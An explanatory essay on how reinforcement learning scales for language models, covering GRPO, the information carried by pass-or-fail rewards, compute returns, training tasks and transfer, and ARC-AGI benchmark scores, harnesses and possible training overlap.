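After pretraining, frontier models learn from their own attempts at tasks, and this phase has grown quickly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model (one that writes out long working before it answers). That was 3.75 percent of its pretraining compute. By July 2025 xAI was showing a chart that suggested Grok 4's reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as its pretraining, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*

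Reinforcement learning needs little human text, so it may reduce the need for data by using more compute. But the model learns very little from each attempt, and developers still have to supply suitable tasks for every skill.

### How attempts become updates

In a common method called GRPO, the model writes, say, 16 attempts at a problem, and the checking software gives each one a 1 or a 0. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The update makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

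Every token in an attempt gets the same number, even if the attempt is thousands of tokens long, so a wrong turn that the model later corrected gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### The information in a pass or a fail

If an attempt has a probability p of success, learning whether it passed gives on average at most

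H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail result carries 1 bit of information on average when the model succeeds half the time, and about 0.011 bits when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. In the second case, a success carries about 10 bits, but successes are rare, and each failure carries only about 0.0014 bits because the model was almost certain to fail.

Pretraining gives feedback on every token. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by Ord, estimates that this feedback provides up to 16 bits of information per token at the start of training and about 3 bits for most of training, once the model can predict much of the text. Ord thinks reasoning models were training on attempts of more than 10,000 tokens, and guesses that attempts at the hardest software tasks took about a million tokens. The table compares the information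 from one attempt with the information from pretraining on the same number of tokens, at 3 bits per token.

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Pretraining advantage, 10,000-token attempt | Pretraining advantage, million-token attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 30,000 times | 3 million times |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 64,000 times | 6.4 million times |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 370,000 times | 37 million times |
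| 0.001 | 0.011 | 2.6 million times | 260 million times |

These are upper limits on what a model could learn in either case. Reinforcement learning also needs more chip time than the table suggests, because a model has to write its attempts one token at a time, which leaves much of the hardware idle. In an estimate of developers' spending, Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5 to 20 percent of their rated speed during reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent during pretraining.

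### Why a few bits can be enough

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, reports that in practice models often improve a lot within ten reinforcement learning updates, a gain it calls basically impossible in ten steps of pretraining. The post argues that this happens because the few bits of information in the reward are about the task. Most of what a model learns by predicting text, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose, has nothing to do with completing a given task, whereas the reward depends only on whether the task succeeded.

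To support this, the post compares reinforcement learning with training a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token. Token-by-token training provides far more bits from the same text but, according to the post, improves the model less. The post gives no measurements, but if the comparison is right, Dwarkesh's description of reinforcement learning as a way to manufacture good examples leaves out something important.

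In the standard setup of Khatri and colleagues, each update uses 768 attempts of up to about 14,000 tokens. The model can therefore generate about 110 million tokens over ten updates, more than half of what Dwarkesh thinks a person hears and reads by adulthood.

A few thousand well-targeted bits of information can be enough to improve a model that almost has a skill, but are too few to teach it English. This is another reason to start from a strong pretrained model, and it explains why the early Atari agents, which had to learn everything from rewards, had to play so much.

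Developers can also give more detailed feedback. A score for partial success could in theory carry up to 32 bits of information, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. A second model can check each step of a solution, but *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that running the checker also takes compute. Distillation gives feedback on every token, because the student model can learn from all the teacher model's predictions, but it requires a teacher that has already been trained.

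### What more compute buys

Khatri's team spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. The pass rate on unseen problems followed an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling on the pass rate. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain in pass rate, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, which is close to a value the team measured, a model makes 90 percent of its possible gain by three times C_mid and 99 percent by ten times C_mid. In the longest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

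The ceiling applies to one model, one method and one set of problems. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent, and longer attempts also raised it. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute, not counting the larger model's extra pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that the ceiling for a family of very small models rose with the amount of text they were pretrained on. When total compute was small, it was better used for pretraining, and the best share for reinforcement learning grew as total compute increased.

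Ord is more pessimistic about the returns. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model write 100 times as much before answering raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20 to 80 percent. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more compute. OpenAI's training curve for the later o3 model follows the same pattern.

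Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Ord estimates that a similar gain from reinforcement learning alone would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. Early increases added little to total training compute, because reinforcement learning was only about 1 percent of it. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total by (1 + 10)/2, or 5.5.

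The low information per attempt doesn't fully explain these poor returns. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less informative, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply. The curve would be flatter only if the information per unit of compute kept falling, which could happen as developers move to harder tasks with longer attempts.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's figure of 10,000 comes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes have no numbers. The figure also depends on the training method, because the best recipe that Khatri's team tested improved more than twice as fast as GRPO for each tenfold increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale than o1. Frontier models have kept improving since Ord wrote in late 2025, but developers don't publish how much of this came from reinforcement learning, so their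 improvement is not a test of his estimate.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *IsoCompute Playbook* that developers with larger compute budgets should have the model make more attempts at each problem, up to a limit. In one set of experiments, 512 attempts remained the best choice even though the team tried up to 2,048. On hard problems, extra attempts help by finding rare successes. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1.6 percent with 16 attempts and 40 percent with 512.

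Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained game-playing agents from scratch and accurately predicted the results of runs up to 100 times larger. In Craftax, a game of survival and exploration, an agent with ten times as much compute as another would outscore it about 78 percent of the time, according to the usual Elo formula for ranking players. The most efficient way to use ten times as much compute was to use 2.7 times as much on each frame and play 3.7 times as many frames, so these agents also needed more experience. The team doubts that such laws hold for every environment.

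### Expert-made tasks and environments

Dwarkesh thinks most recent progress comes from better and broader data, including worked examples by experts and training environments. These environments are simulated workplaces with tasks and a way to score them. Firms that supply this data have advertised for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic company filings. He points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy data by querying a public model but can't see its training tricks, so he takes the short lag as a sign that data matters more.

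Other evidence partly supports him. Epoch AI suspects that reinforcement learning has become much more efficient since o1 and o3, largely because the tasks are better and more varied. In Dwarkesh's own experiments with Han on small models, newer pretraining text helped more than newer training recipes. The four-month lag is weaker evidence, because training tricks also spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs.

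Khatri's experiments count against the view that data explains nearly everything, because changing only the method raised the performance ceiling on the same problems. According to the newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months the company's gains came from later training and more reinforcement learning compute. That account doesn't separate the effect of the compute from that of the tasks it was used for.

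Models may also need fewer problems than one would guess from the industry's revenues. Khatri's mathematics runs reused a set of about 53,000 problems, which is tiny next to a pretraining corpus, though a student who did ten a day would take more than 14 years to finish it. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites earlier work in which using the same problems up to 25 times was nearly as good as using new ones. But mathematics is a favourable case because software can check the answers. For a legal filing, experts may have to write the marking scheme as well as the task.

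### Whether skills transfer

Developers would need far fewer tasks if training on one skill improved many others. DeepMind hoped its early Atari agents would use what they had learned in one game to learn the next, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another, according to Oxford AIGI.

Language models start with much broader knowledge and transfer skills between similar tasks. Khatri's models improved on AIME problems as they trained on other mathematics problems, and a model trained on mathematics and programming together improved steadily at both. Neither result shows that practising mathematics helps a model run a project or negotiate a contract.

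Ord expects reinforcement learning to produce fewer unexpected abilities than pretraining did. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had skills that their developers had not looked for, because their training text covered nearly everything. The 2026 blog post on information efficiency argues that pretraining may not generalise far either, and only seems to because its text covers so many subjects.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and expected another student who did well after 100 hours to have the better career. He also suspected that developers choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would make models look more general than they are.

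### Spreading the cost over many uses

None of this has to stop AI companies from automating a lot of work. As Dwarkesh says, it would not be worth training a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer, because one person can work on only one project at a time. A model can use the same training in billions of sessions. If teaching it a skill cost $100 million and people used that skill a billion times, the training would cost ten cents per use.

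Capabilities have risen quickly despite the inefficiency. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, that task length was at least 16 hours, the longest that METR's tasks can measure reliably. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between, but that can't account for most of the rise.

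Both tests cover work that software can mostly check, where reinforcement learning should do best. They are good evidence that training that uses a lot of data can produce very strong performance in such fields, but weaker evidence about other things people do.

Companies also can't spread the cost of running a model across its uses, as they can with the cost of training. Ord cites a reasoning model that wrote about 30 times as much as the model it was based on, and customers pay for that extra output each time they use it. Epoch AI answers that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

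### Rare tasks, changing jobs and robots

Training costs more per use for skills that are rarely used. If people used the $100 million skill only 10,000 times, training would add $10,000 to the cost of each use. Many jobs consist largely of tasks that are each too uncommon to justify their own training environment. Dwarkesh says software engineering is one of the jobs that regularly involve problems far from the training data, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

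Jobs also change, as when a company adopts new accounting software or a government rewrites its tax rules. An employee learns the new software or rules in a few days. For a simple change, it may be enough for a model to read the new rules in its prompt. If the change calls for a new skill, the developer may have to commission tasks and train the model again.

In robotics, real attempts are also slow and can break things. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, according to Dwarkesh, while models trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work. World models could replace some of the real practice, as they did for game-playing agents. Yann LeCun has long argued for building AI around such models. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), he calls language models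 "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

### Learning after deployment

A deployed language model's parameters normally stay fixed. It can use whatever is in its prompt, including notes from earlier sessions, but it doesn't become more skilled over a year of work as an employee would.

Reinforcement learning from final outcomes alone would be a very slow way to learn. Someone who finished one project a month would get at most 12 bits a year from learning whether each one succeeded. People learn much more than that from a project because they notice along the way which plans went wrong and why, and because a manager can explain their mistakes instead of just giving them a low score.

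Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025 that language models learn to imitate what people say instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. He expects systems that learn continually from experience to overtake them. If he is right, adding reinforcement learning before release isn't enough, because the model still stops learning once it is released.

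A company could try to build an AGI that already knows every kind of work by training it for each one in advance, but this would take a lot of data and compute. Sutskever thinks the ability to learn new work is the better goal, and describes a superintelligence as something like a very capable teenager who is eager to learn any job but doesn't yet know how to do it. Such a system would need to be much more data-efficient than current models. It might still use a lot of compute in total, since thousands of copies would each be learning on the job.

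## Learning new puzzles from a few examples in the ARC-AGI tests

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence roughly as the ability to learn quickly, whatever one already knows. A teenager who can learn any job has this ability. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzle tests are among the most direct comparisons of how much new experience people and machines need to learn something unfamiliar.

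### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He imagines a program that stores a good response to every situation it has met, and handles a new situation by reusing the response to the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it could master any video game without learning anything useful elsewhere. As a real example, he cites OpenAI's player for the game Dota 2, which trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals. Within days of its release to the public, people well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

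For each task, his measure is roughly

intelligence = (skill × generalisation) / (priors + experience)

Generalisation is how far the task goes beyond what the system and its developers could prepare for. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. Priors here include everything relevant that the system knows at the start, but not an inherited way of learning, which Chollet considers part of intelligence itself.

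Chollet's measure leaves out compute. In 2019 he mentioned computational efficiency as a possible addition, but thought efficient use of information was the more useful target for research. A system that learns a task from three examples after a year of computation can therefore score higher than one that learns it from four examples in a second. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence.

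### What a puzzle looks like

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles drawn on coloured grids. In one puzzle, each example has an input grid with a red object and a blue object, and an output grid in which the red object has moved until it touches the blue one. The solver sees about three such pairs and then a new input, for which it has to choose the size of the output grid and fill in every cell. A typical grid has about 90 cells and there are ten colours, so there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to fill it in. The original rules allowed three attempts.

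The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge. People expect objects to hold together and keep existing, and expect some objects to pursue goals. They can also count small numbers and recognise shapes, symmetry, and inside and outside. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that children have this knowledge by about age four. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent. Chollet admits that nobody knows the exact list of innate assumptions, or whether his puzzles capture it.

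### Learning within a prompt

A tester gives a language model one of these puzzles by writing the grids into the prompt as rows of numbers, with a different number for each colour. While the model solves the puzzle, its parameters stay fixed and only the temporary values it calculates from the text change. Its attention layers let the calculation for each new token use all the earlier tokens.

Pretraining shapes those layers to find patterns in the preceding text because these patterns help predict the next token. One simple routine finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Larger models also infer rules from examples. After "dog → dogdog" and "sun → sunsun", they continue "cat →" with "catcat", even if that line appears nowhere in their training text.

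This kind of learning takes very little compute once the model is trained. Three pairs of typical grids and a new input contain about 630 cells, or roughly as many tokens. A model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would use about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP to process them, 160 billion times less than its training took.

Models usually need to do more than read the examples once. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that language models that answer without working through the problem still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. (Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests.) Reasoning models, which can propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another before answering, do much better. The amount of working varies widely. Chollet and Knoop's team found that Gemini 3 Pro solved one puzzle with 96 tokens of working, while Google's slower Deep Think mode used 138,000 on the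 same puzzle.

### Scores and costs on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but needs more steps of reasoning. A puzzle takes people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. At least two people solved each puzzle, though a typical person might not be able to solve them all. Frontier models at first solved only a few percent of the puzzles.

| System | Year | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
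|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with software that makes it refine its answers | 2025 | 54% | $31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 90.4% | Slightly more than earlier top models |

The 2025 figures come from Chollet and colleagues. The contest used a different set of hidden puzzles from the other tests. The score for Opus 5 comes from *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* in The Decoder. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the blogger Alberto reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also passed 90 percent, at a negligible cost per puzzle.

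In late 2025, raising Gemini's score by 23 points required spending 38 times as much per puzzle. Better models then made most of that extra spending unnecessary. These costs exclude training, on which developers of frontier models spend far more.

NVARC used a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, and a different method, test-time training. The team first trained the model on many artificial puzzles, then trained it further on the few examples in each test puzzle. Unlike learning within a prompt, this changes the model's parameters, producing a slightly different network for each puzzle.

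### Very small networks

Some networks do surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1 without any language training. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore laboratory Sapient, has 27 million parameters. One part works slowly and handles planning, while another quickly fills in details. Together they produce an answer, which the network repeatedly feeds back into itself to improve until it produces a signal to stop or reaches a limit. Sapient reported a score of 41 percent after training on about 1,000 puzzles.

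ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirms the result, with a score of 32 percent on hidden puzzles at $1.48 per puzzle, but finds that the planner and worker design contributed little. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about five points. Feeding the answer back into the network to improve it mattered much more. One round of improvement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from using the extra rounds in training, since a network trained with them did better even when it had only one pass to answer.

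HRM's training data included the example pairs from the 400 puzzles it would be tested on, but not the answers. When ARC Prize trained it on those 400 alone, without the other 560, the score fell only from 41 to 31 percent. The network therefore mostly learned each test puzzle separately, with limited help from the others.

To solve a puzzle, HRM receives the input grid and a code number that identifies the puzzle, but not the examples. It learns during training which transformation each code number stands for, so it can't solve a puzzle that was not in its training data unless someone trains it again. A language model can read a new puzzle's examples and attempt it without more training.

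HRM also benefits from its developers' assumption that orientation and colour usually don't matter. They taught it this by training it on up to 1,000 versions of each puzzle, with the grids rotated, mirrored or recoloured. About 300 versions work nearly as well.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau developed the Tiny Recursive Model from HRM, replacing HRM's two parts with a single network of 7 million parameters. The network keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working notes. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes several times and then uses them to revise the answer. It scores 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, attribute much of its score to answering many altered versions of each puzzle and taking a majority vote.

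Isaac Liao and Albert Gu went furthest with CompressARC, which starts from random parameters for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. It has 76,000 parameters and searches for the shortest description of the examples, a practical method related to Solomonoff's preference for short programs. It solves 20 percent of ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one RTX 4070 GPU. At the card's peak rate of about 2.9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, that is at most 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A model the size of DeepSeek's would use 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to write Deep Think's 138,000 tokens. The two methods can therefore use similar compute per puzzle, but CompressARC needs no earlier training run.

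In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu and colleagues treat the puzzles as pictures and use an image network to turn the input picture into the output picture. The network's design assumes that neighbouring cells are related, which a language model has to work out from rows of numbers.

These networks are good evidence that some abstract puzzles can be solved with little data and compute, given suitable assumptions and fresh training for each puzzle. They scored between 2 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that the approach weakens quickly when a puzzle combines several rules. The examples also define each task, so the networks don't need a way to choose what to learn.

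### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests that missing ability. Each of its 135 games takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as door keys, and made later levels depend on what the player learned in earlier ones. They kept only games that at least two of ten members of the public completed on their first try. Most attempts took under ten minutes.

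The score for each level a player completes depends on the number of actions it took:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25 percent on a level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the players who finished the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. Later levels count for more. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games, so 100 percent is well above ordinary human performance.

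The score counts only actions that affect the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the model can do any amount of internal calculation without a penalty. Like the two-hour limit on Atari games, the score therefore measures how much real experience the player needs, but not the compute behind each move.

ARC Prize now reports scores with two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by the model's developer to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to summarise long histories. The table shows scores on the games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models but does not release to the public.

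| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | By July 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July 2026 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The increase from 0.5 to 62.7 percent is the fair measure of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although those scores came from different harnesses.

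A model that learns within a prompt loses whatever drops out of the prompt, so its score depends on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official software discarded Sol's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the text it wrote to a sixth of the previous amount. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts such settings if any customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test.

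### Fewer actions but not less compute

With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Once a frontier model grasps how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, the foundation had expected machines to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded. Astra wrote compact notes on the rules, object positions and its planned moves. In another harness that let it run code, it built a small library of programs for one maze game, including one that checked its predictions against what happened.

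The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses, and estimates that the energy their brains used would cost well under a cent as electricity. Price is a rough guide to compute, but Astra clearly used more resources than people did.

Longer thinking did not always increase the cost. Astra's full run with the Provider Adapter cost $23,457 with reasoning off and $17,332 at the maximum reasoning setting. Thinking more about each move probably saved enough moves to offset the added cost.

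### Had training already covered such puzzles?

Chollet's formula divides by everything relevant a system knows beforehand, while the action count covers only its experience in the game. Astra's result could therefore mean either that its training gave it a general ability to learn quickly, or that its training included so many similar games that it had little left to learn.

There is direct evidence that training covered material from the older tests. While working on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The puzzles use those colours, but the prompt didn't mention them or name the test. A company can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, then train it on its correct solutions. Chollet and colleagues think training probably covered ARC-AGI-1 and 2 to some extent, by accident or by design, but they can't say how much this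 raised the scores.

ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because its hidden games use different rules from the 25 public ones. But developers can train on many invented games in the same format, much as they build practice environments for office work. Opus 5 was the first record holder whose developer could have done this after the format became public. Anthropic has not said what caused the improvement.

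Results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, give some reason for suspicion. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less on these games than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games, but his results can't show what Anthropic used and aren't evidence about Astra.

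The comparison with people has the same weakness, because adult testers also bring experience, as they did to the Atari games. Astra, already trained, learned these games from as little play as experienced adults did. That is strong evidence against the claim that deep learning systems always need far more examples of a new task than people do, and it fits the idea that one very large training run can make later learning quick. It is much less certain how widely this applies. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that its games, unlike most work, have fixed rules and definite goals.

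Chollet suggested a better test in 2019. Developers would train a system on one game, and an independent examiner would then write variants that need new strategies and measure how much practice the system takes to master each one. For a frontier model, the examiner would also need to know what was in the training data, which the developers don't disclose.
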